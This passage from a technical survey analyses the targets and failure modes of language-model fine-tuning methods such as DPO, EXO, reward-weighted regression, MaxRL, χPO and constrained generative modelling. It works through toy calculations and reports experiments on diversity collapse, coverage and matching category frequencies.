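Substituting the first equation into the second cancels β·log Z(x). Replacing pβ with the trainable model πθ gives the model's own prediction of the preference. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded choices, with y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the other:

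L_DPO = −E[log σ(β·log(πθ(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x)) − β·log(πθ(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x)))]

In the three-output example, people would prefer B to A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The loss is lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios is also 1. At β = 0.5 the difference is 2, which multiplies the base model's odds of B over A by e² ≈ 7.4, the same factor as the tilt.

The optimum is the tilt only under several conditions:

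- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r.
- The comparisons link all the outputs, directly or through other outputs.
- There are enough labels to reveal the preference probabilities.
- The network can represent the tilt.

The pairs need not come from the base model. Their source affects which comparisons the data contain and how much each one counts, but the distribution that DPO tilts is still the π0 in the formula.

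The condition about linked comparisons matters because, if the data compare only A and B, the loss fixes the ratio between their probabilities but does not constrain the probability of C. The correct target, 0.10, 0.32 and 0.58, then has the same loss as a model with probabilities 0.24, 0.76 and 0. A model that answers C 99 per cent of the time also has the same loss, provided its probabilities for A and B are in the right ratio.

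If every recorded comparison between two answers favours the same one, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between them, whatever the value of β. The loss has a finite optimum because people sometimes disagree or because the fitted model generalises across pairs.

### EXO and the direction of the divergence

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO fits the tilted distribution with the wrong divergence. KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, whereas DPO's loss corresponds to forward KL. Their alternative, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), minimises reverse KL.

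The argument is simplest for one pair. Let s be the true probability that people prefer the first answer and m the model's prediction. The average DPO loss is

−s·log m − (1 − s)·log(1 − m) = KL(s||m) + constant

where KL(s||m) compares the two-way choices. The average is over people's preferences, which makes this a forward divergence. EXO uses KL(m||s) instead.

Ji and colleagues extend the comparison from pairs to groups of K base-model outputs. DPO then normalises exp(r) and (πθ/π0)^β within each group and compares them. As K grows, the loss approaches the forward KL from π0·exp(r) to π0·(πθ/π0)^β, both normalised over all outputs. These two distributions match when πθ is the tilt at temperature β.

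The direction matters when the model cannot match the target. Take the earlier target with probability 0.495 on Left, 0.01 on Middle and 0.495 on Right. Suppose the base model is uniform, β is 1, and every pair appears equally often with known preference probabilities. The average divergence per pair is:

| Model (Left, Middle, Right) | DPO's direction | EXO's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.40 | 0.85 |
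| Concentrated (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.74 | 0.64 |

DPO's direction favours the spread-out model and EXO's favours the concentrated one, just as forward and reverse KL did for whole distributions.

The objection is correct about the direction of the KL divergence, but that does not make DPO's target wrong. Under the conditions above, both losses have the same optimum, so the direction matters only when the model cannot represent that optimum or training stops before reaching it. Calling DPO a forward-KL method also overstates the coverage its usual data can provide. The equivalence holds for whole distributions only with large groups of base-model outputs, and a dataset of pairs constrains only the answers it links.

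## Theory: convergence, limited data and limited models

Even if a loss has its minimum at the target, training can produce the wrong model. Training may not reach the minimum, the available samples may put the minimum in the wrong place, or the model may be unable to represent the target. Reward-weighted likelihood in the three-output example (outputs A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 3) shows why convergence and accuracy with limited data need separate proofs. If the model has one adjustable score per output, the loss is convex in the scores, so gradient descent finds the best fit to the batch. But if the batch contains no C, the best fit is a model that never answers C.

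### Repeated tilting

Reweighting a model's own samples by exp(r/β) compounds from round to round, as in the earlier example where two rounds halved β. If each round fits π_k·exp(r/β) exactly, where π_k is the current model, the model after k rounds is proportional to

π0·exp(k·r/β)

which is the tilt at temperature β/k. A larger β makes each round gentler, but enough rounds still move almost everything to the highest reward.

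The target stays put if each round also has a penalty for distance from the base model. Let q be the next model, and let each round maximise

E_q[r] − β·KL(q||π0) − η·KL(q||π_k)

If π_k is proportional to π0·exp(a_k·r), the solution is another tilt, with

a_{k+1} = (η·a_k + 1)/(β + η)

For any positive β, a_k converges to 1/β, the intended tilt. With β = η = 0.5, C's probability is 12, 31 and 44 per cent after one, two and three rounds, and it converges to 58 per cent. Without the base-model penalty, a_k grows by 1/η every round, and C's probability is 58 per cent after one round and 99 after two. Limiting the size of each step, as the η penalty does here, slows this drift but doesn't change the distribution it converges to.

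### What reward-weighted regression converges to

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved convergence for repeated tilting with the reward itself as the weight. They study general decision problems, in which an agent in state s picks action a. Their exact update is

π_{n+1}(a|s) = π_n(a|s)·Q_n(s,a)/V_n(s)

where Q_n(s,a) is the expected total reward after choosing a, and V_n(s) is the average of Q_n over the current policy's choices. In a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If only finished outputs earn rewards and there is no discounting, Q_n for one token equals V_n for the next state. The intermediate factors then cancel along the output, leaving

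π_{n+1}(y|x) = π_n(y|x)·R(x,y)/E_n[R]

where R is the reward and E_n is the average over the current model. Token-by-token updates are therefore the same as reweighting whole outputs.

The average reward after one round is E_n[R²]/E_n[R], which equals E_n[R] + Var(R)/E_n[R], so the average rises unless all the model's outputs earn the same reward. Adding 1 to the rewards in the three-output example makes them all positive, and one round then raises the average from 1.33 to 1.54.

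Rising rewards could still level off below the maximum. Štrupl and colleagues rule this out under the following assumptions:

- All rewards are positive and bounded.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability.
- Every update is exact, with no sampling error.
- The policy can represent any distribution, so it has no function approximation.

They also need compact state and action spaces and some continuity conditions, which hold automatically in finite problems. The policy then converges to an optimal one that puts all its probability on the best actions. In finite problems, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

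That factor depends on the ratio between the best value and the next best, so adding a constant to every reward changes the speed of convergence. With rewards of 1, 2 and 4, C overtakes B in the fifth round. With 100, 101 and 103, it takes 174 rounds. Exponential weights remove this dependence, but Štrupl and colleagues show that a nonlinear transformation of the reward can change which policy is optimal. For example, a guaranteed reward of 1 has a higher mean than an even chance of 0 or 1.8, but the averages of exp(r) are 2.7 and 3.5. This matters when the same output can receive different rewards, since exponentiation preserves the ranking if each output has one fixed reward.

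The theorem concerns reward maximisation, so it does not guarantee that the algorithm reaches pβ at a chosen temperature. It also provides little information about neural networks. The demonstration uses a small grid world in which the algorithm has nearly exact values. With function approximation, according to the paper, the algorithm can be expected to converge to a local optimum at best.

The theorem does not specify how the final policy divides its probability among equally good actions. For exact updates on whole outputs, the formula above multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same as in the base model. With a right-or-wrong reward, one round produces the filtered model, and further rounds leave it unchanged.

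### Collapse in image generators

In *SIFR*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated reward-weighted training on flow models. These image generators start from random noise and follow a learned velocity field, which specifies how a partly formed image should change. In each round, the model generates images and is trained on them to minimise the squared error in velocity, weighted by reward. If the model fits its training target exactly in each round, k rounds multiply the ratio of the probability densities of images x and y by (r(x)/r(y))^k, where r is the reward. If x has a reward 10 per cent higher than y, 50 rounds multiply the ratio by about 117.

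They attribute the collapse to this concentration and to the lack of an explicit push away from poor samples when weights are non-negative. Their remedy, SIFR, gives below-average samples negative weights and uses a penalty to limit how far the velocity field can drift from a reference model. They tested replacing the negative weights with zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a learned preference score as the reward. Training collapsed with or without the drift penalty, but remained stable when they used both negative weights and the penalty.

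Liao and colleagues conclude that regularisation alone can't replace negative weights. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because SIFR's default reference is a moving average of recent models, and a penalty toward that average limits the speed of repeated tilting. The test doesn't include positive weights with a penalty toward the original model, which would also need to be strong enough. RAM, a competing method that pulls toward the pretrained model, collapsed on the FLUX.2 Klein generator after round 300, with a coefficient of 1 on the pull and 100 or 1,000 on the reward term.

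Exact tilting also can't explain every kind of collapse. It reduces variety but raises the average reward. Poor samples lose probability even without negative weights, because probabilities must add up to one. If image quality as measured by the reward falls, the cause must be errors in fitting or sampling.

### Sampling noise when the model sets its own target

Sampling error alone can reduce variety. Suppose a model draws m answers from itself, refits exactly to their frequencies, and repeats, with no reward involved. An answer missing from one batch then has probability zero and never returns. The expected probability of every answer stays the same across rounds, but the chance that two draws differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/m each round. With m = 100, it halves in 69 rounds.

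In their distribution-matching analysis, Huang and colleagues study a version of this process with gradient steps, which they call iterative self-distillation:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + (η/m)·Σ_i ∇log πθ(y_i)

Here η is the step size and the m outputs y_i come from the current model. The average of ∇log πθ over the model's own outputs is zero, so the expected change in the parameters is zero as well. Let H(θ) be the entropy of the output distribution, the average of −log πθ, which is larger for a more spread-out model. The theorem requires H to be concave along every possible update. If its second derivative in the update's direction is at most −μ, for some μ ≥ 0, then

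E[H(θ_{k+1})] ≤ H(θ_k) − μ·η²·Tr(F)/(2m)

where Tr(F) is the total variance of ∇log πθ. The proof is a Taylor expansion in which the linear term averages to zero and the quadratic term is negative. Larger batches reduce the guaranteed loss of entropy, and smaller steps reduce it more.

The theorem's concavity assumption can fail for a network. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but a network's parameters set scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. With two answers and a single score, entropy is concave in the score only while the likelier answer has less than about 82 per cent of the probability. Above that, small zero-mean changes in the score raise the expected entropy. The theorem therefore does not prove that gradient noise drives a model all the way to one answer. Exact refitting does not have this limit, because its noise acts directly on the probabilities.

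Huang and colleagues ran self-distillation with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems, and entropy trended downward. They then reversed the sign of the update, so each step lowered the probability of the output the model had just produced. Entropy often rose on individual steps, but occasional large drops outweighed the increases, as the theorem predicts for any zero-mean update. These runs used one random seed and measured entropy, not the curvature the theorem assumes.

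Subtracting the average reward can remove part of the noise. When all samples earn the same reward, this makes the update zero. In the reinforcement-learning runs, subtracting such a baseline slowed the loss of entropy, and the model eventually reached a similar training reward.

A fixed target makes noise less harmful because later updates can correct earlier errors, but the amount of noise still depends on the loss. Huang and colleagues compare two ways of training a student model to match a fixed teacher. Supervised training raises the log-probability of the teacher's outputs, and its updates stay noisy even when the student matches the teacher. On-policy distillation minimises reverse KL on the student's outputs, weighting each by log(teacher/student). This weight is zero for every output once the models match, but it can be very large when they differ greatly.

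The experiments fit this account. When the teachers were made by training the student's starting model for 50 to 200 steps of GRPO, on-policy distillation scored on average 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points higher than supervised training across three mathematics benchmarks. With a much stronger teacher, supervised training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.3 to 47.5 per cent, while on-policy distillation lowered it to 3.2. Both methods brought another student, which started at 53.6 per cent, close to the same teacher's score of 72.3. Both losses are minimised when the student matches the teacher, so the failure comes from training or from limits on what the student can represent.

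### MaxRL and the conditional KL penalty

For a right-or-wrong reward, let ρ be the model's current success rate on a prompt, and let π⁺ be the current model conditioned on a correct answer. Each correct answer has probability πθ(y)/ρ under π⁺, so the log-ratio of π⁺ to πθ is always log(1/ρ), and

KL(π⁺||πθ) = −log ρ

Minimising forward KL from the model's own correct answers is therefore the same as maximising the logarithm of its success rate. Huang and colleagues identify this as the limiting objective of MaxRL (maximum likelihood reinforcement learning), which Tajwar and co-authors proposed in 2026. The gradient of this objective is ∇ρ/ρ, the ordinary policy gradient divided by the success rate, so a prompt that the model solves once in 100 attempts gets 100 times its usual weight.

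MaxRL also has versions of finite order K, which multiply the policy gradient by

(1 − (1 − ρ)^K)/ρ

The order-K objective is −Σ (1 − ρ)^k/k for k from 1 to K, where ρ is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Each (1 − ρ)^k is the chance that k sampled answers are all wrong, so the objective combines the failure rates for different numbers of attempts. Its gradient is the gradient of ρ multiplied by (1 − (1 − ρ)^K)/ρ. At K = 1 this factor is 1, which gives the ordinary policy gradient. At K = 8 it is 7.7 when ρ is 0.01 and 2.0 when ρ is 0.5.

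This changes how much weight training gives each prompt. Within a prompt, the exact MaxRL gradient has the same direction as the ordinary gradient, and any model that is always correct gets the best possible score. MaxRL therefore has no term that restores a correct answer after sampling noise has removed it.

Total entropy is a poor way to detect such a loss. Huang and colleagues split it into

H(πθ) = h(ρ) + ρ·H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ)·H(π⁻)

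where π⁻ is the model conditioned on a wrong answer and h(ρ) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome, at most log 2. In their runs, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If the two entropies were 60 and 20, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 would lower the total from about 52.5 to 28.5 without any change in the variety of correct answers.

They propose a penalty on the part that matters, called conditional KL:

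KL(π⁺||π0⁺)

where π0⁺ is the filtered model. To estimate its gradient, training takes log(πθ/π0) for each correct answer in a group and subtracts the average over the group's correct answers. Correct answers that have gained more than the average receive a penalty, those that have gained less receive a bonus, and wrong answers receive neither.

In the objective ρ − β·KL(π⁺||π0⁺), the success rate ρ and the distribution of correct answers π⁺ can vary independently. For every positive β, the optimum is therefore ρ = 1 and π⁺ = π0⁺, which is the filtered model. With the ordinary KL penalty, the optimum approaches the filtered model only as β goes to zero. The reverse KL in this objective also stays finite because it includes only correct answers.

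The estimator needs at least two correct answers in a group. The experiments sampled four answers per prompt, so on a problem with a 10 per cent success rate the penalty would act in only about 5 per cent of groups, which leaves rare answers to hard problems with the least protection. In runs on the MATH dataset, a conditional penalty with coefficient 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with coefficient 0.3 and reached higher accuracy.

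### Coverage

An offline method learns from a fixed dataset, so it depends on which outputs the dataset contains. Let π_ref be the distribution that produced the data. The coverage coefficient of a distribution q is

C(q) = E_q[q(y)/π_ref(y)] = E_ref[(q(y)/π_ref(y))²]

The coefficient C(q) is 1 when q equals π_ref and infinite when q includes outputs that π_ref never produces. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, with data from the base model, C(pβ) is about 34, which is the reciprocal of the effective-sample-size ratio of 2.9 per cent. A model that always produces output C has a coefficient of 100.

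Coverage matters even more when people's preferences are the only evidence about the reward. Let e(y) be the error of the learned reward on output y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_q[|e|] = E_ref[(q/π_ref)·|e|] ≤ √C(q) · √E_ref[e²]

A reward model can thus be accurate on average over the data and badly wrong on the outputs that training comes to favour.

Suppose the base model gives output D a probability of one in a million. Every output's true reward is 0, but the learned reward for D is 5. This error adds only 0.000025 to the mean squared error. But at β = 0.1, the exponential tilt multiplies D's weight by e^50, and D gets essentially all the probability. The KL penalty for always answering D is 0.1·log(10^6), or about 1.4, too small to offset the mistaken reward of 5. If the penalty were β·C(q) instead, the best distribution would multiply D's probability by only about 26.

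C(q) is one plus the χ² divergence of q from π_ref. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that studied entropy and conditional KL) builds a preference-learning method on this divergence. Under all-policy concentrability, the amount of data needed grows with the largest C(q) among all the models that training could select, while under single-policy concentrability it grows only with the C(q) of the model one hopes to match. In the example with D, C(q) is a million for the model that always answers D, so an all-policy guarantee would require enough data to rule that model out, even if the goal is only to match a well-covered model.

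Zhu and co-authors (2023) proved that the performance of PPO and DPO depends on all-policy coverage in a simplified setting with linear models. DPO's loss can have the right optimum with unlimited data, but with limited data DPO can favour poorly covered answers whose implied rewards are too high. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this overoptimisation to the algorithm, because a more cautious algorithm can do better with the same data.

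Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Write u for πθ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO's reward formula is r = β·log u plus a constant for the prompt. χPO combines the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which changes the formula to

r = β·(u + log u) + constant

The constant cancels between two answers as before. If one answer has u = 1, giving another a reward 5 higher at β = 0.1 requires u = e^50 under DPO but u ≈ 47 under χPO. Noise in a few labels therefore has far less effect on a model trained with χPO.

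Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also show that a common alternative, adding a supervised loss to DPO, does not achieve this guarantee in general. The existing proofs for that approach assume that the set of models is convex, which is not true of neural networks. Huang and colleagues also prove that single-policy guarantees are impossible for general preferences that no single reward can explain.

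These guarantees concern true expected reward. χPO gives up the usual target, the exponential tilt, in exchange for robustness to reward errors. This tradeoff makes sense for a learned reward, but less so when a program can check every answer. χPO also isn't guaranteed to match a model whose outputs are missing from the data, because that model's coverage coefficient is infinite.

### When the model cannot represent the target

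A network may be unable to represent the target even with perfect data. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some autoregressive models and simple checks, no autoregressive model can reproduce the filtered model. In that case, KL-regularised reinforcement learning with a small β can score a poor approximation above a better one. The five-output example has base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three outputs are correct. Suppose only two models are available. The first is correct 93 per cent of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered model. The second is correct 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output, and its distance from the filtered model is 0.54. The second model scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

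Dymetman tests this mechanism in a toy experiment small enough for exact calculation. Outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35 per cent of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before. It can't use the first token when choosing the third, so it can't represent the filtered model. Training starts from the base model and uses exact gradients, which removes sampling noise.

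| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. As β falls, the success rate approaches 1, but the total variation distance from the filtered model ends near 0.67, while Dymetman found another bigram model with a distance of about 0.37. The forward KL from the filtered model ends at about 6.3, compared with a minimum of 1.02 among bigram models. Repeating the experiment with eight random base models gave the same pattern.

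Limited capacity explains only part of this collapse. A bigram model that is always correct can use each middle token with only one first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. The further collapse from three sequences to 000 alone is a failure of optimisation. A bigram model can represent any mixture of 000, 111 and 222, which together have about 51 per cent of the filtered model's probability. Mixing them in the base model's proportions is also always correct, and it is closer to the base model than 000 alone, so it has a higher KL-regularised objective.

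Another result in the same paper supports this reading. When Dymetman replaced the bigram model with one that could represent the filtered model exactly, training at small β still collapsed. Such a model can represent every distribution with positive probabilities, and the objective is strictly concave in those probabilities, so training cannot get stuck in a false optimum. Training instead reaches a region where the neglected sequences have so little probability that their gradients almost vanish. Starting from a model trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

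The toy model is also more limited than a real fine-tuned network because the bigram family doesn't contain even the base model, which chooses its third token using both earlier ones. Real fine-tuning usually starts from an exact copy of the base model. Limited capacity is still a problem under a different divergence. The best bigram model by forward KL keeps much more variety, but it is correct only 39 per cent of the time, barely more often than the base model.

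## Experiments in which the correct distribution is known

Dymetman could measure the bigram model's distance from the filtered model because 27 sequences are few enough to list. Other researchers have built larger tasks with known answers, such as a mixture with a given share of samples in each peak, or stories in which half of the lawyers are women. They can measure how far a trained model is from the known answer and attribute the remaining distance to training, sampling or the model's limits. This design can't show what happens under a flawed reward, because the reward or the list of desired averages is correct by definition.

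In a simulation, researchers can calculate the whole target distribution. With a real language model, they usually know only the desired averages, or the target's probabilities up to the normalizing constant Z(x). A model can match the desired averages without being the distribution closest to the base model that does so, so a good test of averages also measures the distance from the base model.

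### Simulations with Gaussian mixtures

Smith and colleagues tested both of their losses on a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into a number through many small random steps. CGM-relax penalises the squared error in the averages, while CGM-reward estimates the tilt from base-model samples and then trains toward it. The base model's outputs follow a mixture of two bell curves, one on each side of zero. For any desired share of outputs in the right-hand peak, the best solution is an exponential tilt with a known KL divergence from the base model. The task was to raise that share from 50 to 80 per cent. Both losses produced models close to the exact tilt, provided that λ was small enough for CGM-relax and that CGM-reward had enough samples.

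In one series of runs, the goal was to halve the probability of the right-hand peak, which started anywhere from 0.8 down to about 0.0001, using 100 samples per step. At a base probability of 0.01, both losses cut the calibration error by 80 to 90 per cent. At 0.001 they cut it by about 50 per cent, even though only one batch in ten would contain a sample from the peak. Results were worse for even rarer peaks. The CGM-relax figures are somewhat favourable because Smith and colleagues tried six values of λ and reported the one with the lowest error. When the base probability was below 0.1, CGM-relax also moved further from the base model than the exact tilt does.

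Raising a rare peak's probability to 80 per cent worked better than halving it, probably because each increase makes the peak more common in later batches, whereas halving makes it rarer. Both losses accurately raised the probability to 80 per cent from a base of 0.001, which requires a KL divergence of about 5. Below 0.001, some CGM-relax runs happened to sample the peak often enough to come near the exact tilt, while others stayed at the base model. CGM-reward stayed at the base model every time. At a base probability of 0.0001, its 100,000 preliminary samples would include about ten from the peak, enough for a rough estimate of the tilt, so it probably failed there because of training, not because of the target.

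The two losses differed most when there were many constraints. Smith and colleagues combined k independent two-peak mixtures into a k-dimensional model and set a target of 80 per cent of samples being positive in each dimension. With batches of 10,000, CGM-relax removed most of the error for k up to 1,000. CGM-reward did well with fewer than 10 constraints, but beyond 30 it usually couldn't start, because no reweighting of the preliminary samples had the desired averages. Such a reweighting requires at least one sample that is positive in at least 80 per cent of dimensions. Among 100,000 base samples, about 70 meet this condition when k is 30, but only about one does when k is 50.

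CGM-relax still did better when the experimenters gave CGM-reward the exact tilt parameters. CGM-reward's target was then correct, so its remaining error must have come from training. But CGM-relax again moved further from the base model than necessary, and the excess grew in proportion to k.

They also tried an augmented Lagrangian method, which combines the squared penalty with a running estimate of the tilt parameters. In principle, this removes the error that CGM-relax leaves at any positive λ. The method did better than CGM-relax at halving rare peaks, worse at raising them, and about as well with many constraints. It also needs an extra setting for how often to update the estimate.

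### Gender balance in generated stories

The largest CGM experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter instruction-following language model. When the model wrote children's stories about a lawyer, 18 per cent of the lawyers were women, compared with 41 per cent of US attorneys in 2024. Smith and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of men and women in each of eight professions. Asking for equal probabilities in the prompt reduced the imbalance, but much of it remained, so they kept the request in the prompt and also fine-tuned the model.

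They measured imbalance as the difference between the numbers of men and women divided by their sum, using 2,048 stories per profession and five training runs per method. They also trained Gemma with the earlier method of Khalifa and colleagues, using the same estimated tilt and batch size as for CGM-reward, so the two methods differed mainly in that CGM-reward minimises reverse KL and the earlier method minimises forward KL. CGM-reward achieved a slightly better balance at the same distance from the base model, and the difference was statistically significant. CGM-relax left less than a third as much imbalance as the earlier method but moved further from the base model.

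The total change was modest. Even with the weakest regularisation, the KL divergences in the two directions added up to less than 1.7, or less than 0.01 per token. For comparison, an exact tilt to 50 per cent women requires a sum of about 0.5 for a profession that starts at 18 per cent and 1.3 for one that starts at 5 per cent.

The gender measurement is less reliable. A short program looks for a pronoun at the start of the second sentence, then for a title or a recognisable first name. Stories without a clear gender count as zero in the training constraint, and the imbalance score ignores them. A model could therefore get a perfect score with 18 women, 18 men and 64 characters of unclear gender, although the KL penalty discourages such a large change.

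Smith and colleagues also tested six professions left out of training. Four became significantly more balanced, and two became less balanced. The losses contain no term for prompts outside the training set, so anyone who needs balance in a particular profession would have to include it in training or check it separately.

### Proteins and animal pictures

Two further CGM experiments used targets from outside the model. Protein generators produce too few structures with beta strands, a common local shape in protein chains. Smith and colleagues used 99 constraints to describe the mix of shapes in natural proteins. CGM-relax brought the generated mix nearly five times closer to the natural one for Genie2, a small diffusion model, and about twice as close for ESM3-open, a masked language model with 1.4 billion parameters. CGM-reward worked only after they cut the list to 15 constraints, and its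 gains were smaller. Adding sampling noise to Genie2 also increased variety, but 74 per cent of the resulting structures failed a plausibility test, compared with 14 per cent after CGM-relax.

The image experiment shows that an overall score can hide errors. TarFlow, an image generator with 463 million parameters, drew lions in 36 per cent of its wildlife pictures and rarely drew foxes or wolves. The goal was an equal share for each of six animals, and CGM-relax reduced the total variation distance from that uniform distribution from 0.306 to 0.101. But in the best model's published proportions, tigers fell from 12.6 to 8.5 per cent and cheetahs from 17.5 to 10.9, so both ended further from the target of 16.7. About 8 per cent of the pictures showed none of the six animals, and counting them as a seventh class with a target of zero raises the distance to about 0.15. Image realism also got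 worse by a standard measure. CGM-reward barely changed the proportions.

### Controlled generation from 2020 to 2023

Khalifa and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on language models in 2020. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for each of 17 yes-or-no requirements: nine required words, four lists of topic words and four classifier labels such as "very positive". The target was the filtered model. Their method, which minimises forward KL, ended closer to this target than three reinforcement-learning baselines and produced more varied text. One baseline used the target's unnormalised probability as its reward, and on the "very positive" task it produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples. A PPO baseline with a KL penalty satisfied the requirements slightly more often than forward KL, but two sentences made up about 80 per cent of its output on that task.

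Even a perfectly trained PPO model would have been some distance from the target, because the optimum under a KL penalty is a tilt of the base model at a particular β, which differs from the filtered model. This difference can't explain the two repeated sentences, though, because the tilt preserves the base model's ratios among acceptable texts.

A second set of experiments adjusted the averages of a GPT-2 model that writes biographies.

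| Share of biographies | Before | Desired | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (only constraint) | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The last four rows come from a single run with four constraints. Some of the shortfall may come from the target. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting the tilt parameters once the total squared error in the estimated averages fell below 0.01. With one constraint, that allows a target with only 40 per cent women, so a model with 36.7 per cent could have been close to the distribution it was trained on. This tolerance can't explain the result for science, because that target could be no lower than about 30 per cent.

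In 2023, Go and colleagues extended this work to 13 tasks and four divergences. The tasks included positive sentiment, required words, balanced biographies, code that compiles, and summaries that name only people and places in the source. They scored each trained model by every divergence that was finite for its target, to check whether minimising one divergence also reduced the others.

Training with reverse KL as the loss often did not bring the model closer to the target by other measures. On the sentiment task, the reverse-KL model had the highest sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it failed to reduce the other three divergences, and its output became less varied. Forward KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon each reduced all four divergences, with Jensen–Shannon best overall. The rankings differed on other tasks. Reverse KL did best on gender balance in biographies.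 Another task aimed to make text about Muslims as favourable as text about Christians, and on average the methods closed only about two fifths of the gap. Total variation did poorly there, as expected, because the base model was already near the target and total variation's pseudo-rewards don't shrink as the model approaches it.

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with versions of GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models scored better on sentiment, but the ranking of the four losses stayed about the same. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about modern ones.

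### Why Jensen–Shannon can win on forward KL

On the required-word tasks, training with forward KL gave the worst result, even when measured by forward KL. This is possible because forward KL and Jensen–Shannon both have their minimum at the target, and their pseudo-rewards are nearly proportional close to it. If u is the ratio of target to model probability, forward KL's pseudo-reward is u − 1 and Jensen–Shannon's is log((1 + u)/2), which is about (u − 1)/2 when u is near 1. A model that gets close to the target under either loss therefore has a low forward KL. In a run of limited length, training with the loss that has less noisy gradients can bring the model closer to the target.

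Forward KL has noisier gradients because its pseudo-reward grows linearly with u. If the tokens of a 40-token text have log-probabilities averaging 0.1 lower under the model than under the target, the text's u is e^4 ≈ 55, and its pseudo-reward is 54 under forward KL and 3.3 under Jensen–Shannon. For a text with u = 2, the values are 1 and 0.41. The first text therefore has 8 times as much influence as the second under Jensen–Shannon, but 54 times as much under forward KL, where one such text can dominate a whole batch.

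This difference develops during training. At the start of a required-word task, u has only two values. For "amazing", which appears in about one base-model text in 1,000, u is 1,000 for texts with the word and 0 for the rest. At that point, after subtracting the average pseudo-reward, the two losses give the same update apart from a constant factor. The updates differ once training has changed the model and u varies among texts with the word. The ratios were much less extreme in the gender task for Gemma. If 18 per cent of the characters in a profession are women, u starts at about 2.8 for stories about women and 0.6 for stories about men. That may be why forward KL was only slightly worse there.

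Go and colleagues tested whether limited model capacity caused forward KL to lag by using targets that the model could represent exactly. Forward KL still lagged and its pseudo-rewards still varied widely, so the problem doesn't require misspecification. Reverse KL lost variety early in these runs but recovered it later. Larger batches made forward KL less noisy without closing the gap, which suggests that batch noise is not the whole explanation. The scores are importance sampling estimates, which can miss target outputs absent from the samples, so the comparison is less certain for models that have lost variety.

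### Matching category frequencies with GRPO

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, use reinforcement learning to give each category of output a chosen frequency. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, and a program sorts them into categories and counts them. Each answer then earns a reward that depends on its category's target share P* and observed share P:

- Squared error: P* − P
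- Forward KL: P*/P − 1
- Reverse KL: log(P*/P)
- Jensen–Shannon: ½·log((1 + P*/P)/2)

GRPO then trains the model on these rewards. The last three are the f-DPG pseudo-rewards from the earlier section, applied to categories instead of whole outputs, with a factor of ½ for Jensen–Shannon. The squared-error reward gives the same gradient as the penalty in CGM-relax, apart from a factor of 2. The target fixes only the category shares, so many distributions satisfy it. GRPO's KL penalty favours those that stay close to the starting model.

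In the first test, Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, chose among five options, none of them right or wrong. One prompt, for example, asked it to name one of five oceans. One target distribution gave each option a probability of one fifth, and the other gave three options one third each and the remaining two zero. The table shows results on new topics, averaged over three runs. Lower divergence is better, and invalid answers are those outside the five options.

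| Training reward | Divergence, five options | Invalid | Divergence, three options | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.090 | 0.7% | 0.200 | 0.8% |
| Forward KL | 0.047 | 1.9% | 0.147 | 3.1% |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 | 1.4% | 0.185 | 4.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.072 | 0.6% | 0.191 | 1.0% |

Training on forward KL gave the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, lower than training on Jensen–Shannon itself. As a category becomes rare in the model's output, the forward-KL reward keeps growing, while the squared-error reward can't exceed the category's target share. Noise, forward KL's main weakness in f-DPG, also matters less here because counting five categories is much less noisy than estimating probability ratios for whole texts. When the prompts no longer listed the options, the average divergence more than doubled and the share of invalid answers rose to between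 9.8 and 24.4 per cent, depending on the reward and target.

Kulkarni and colleagues then combined the category rewards with a reward for correct answers. The model could solve mathematics problems in any of five human languages and programming problems in any of five programming languages, after short supervised training taught it to use all of these languages. With a reward for correctness alone, the model drifted toward Chinese on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), Spanish on MATH (competition mathematics) and Python on programming. Each of the four category rewards kept the mathematics answers close to an even split across languages. When the target excluded two languages, reverse KL gave the best fit on all three datasets. On programming, its median divergence was 0.006, versus 0.095 for squared error.

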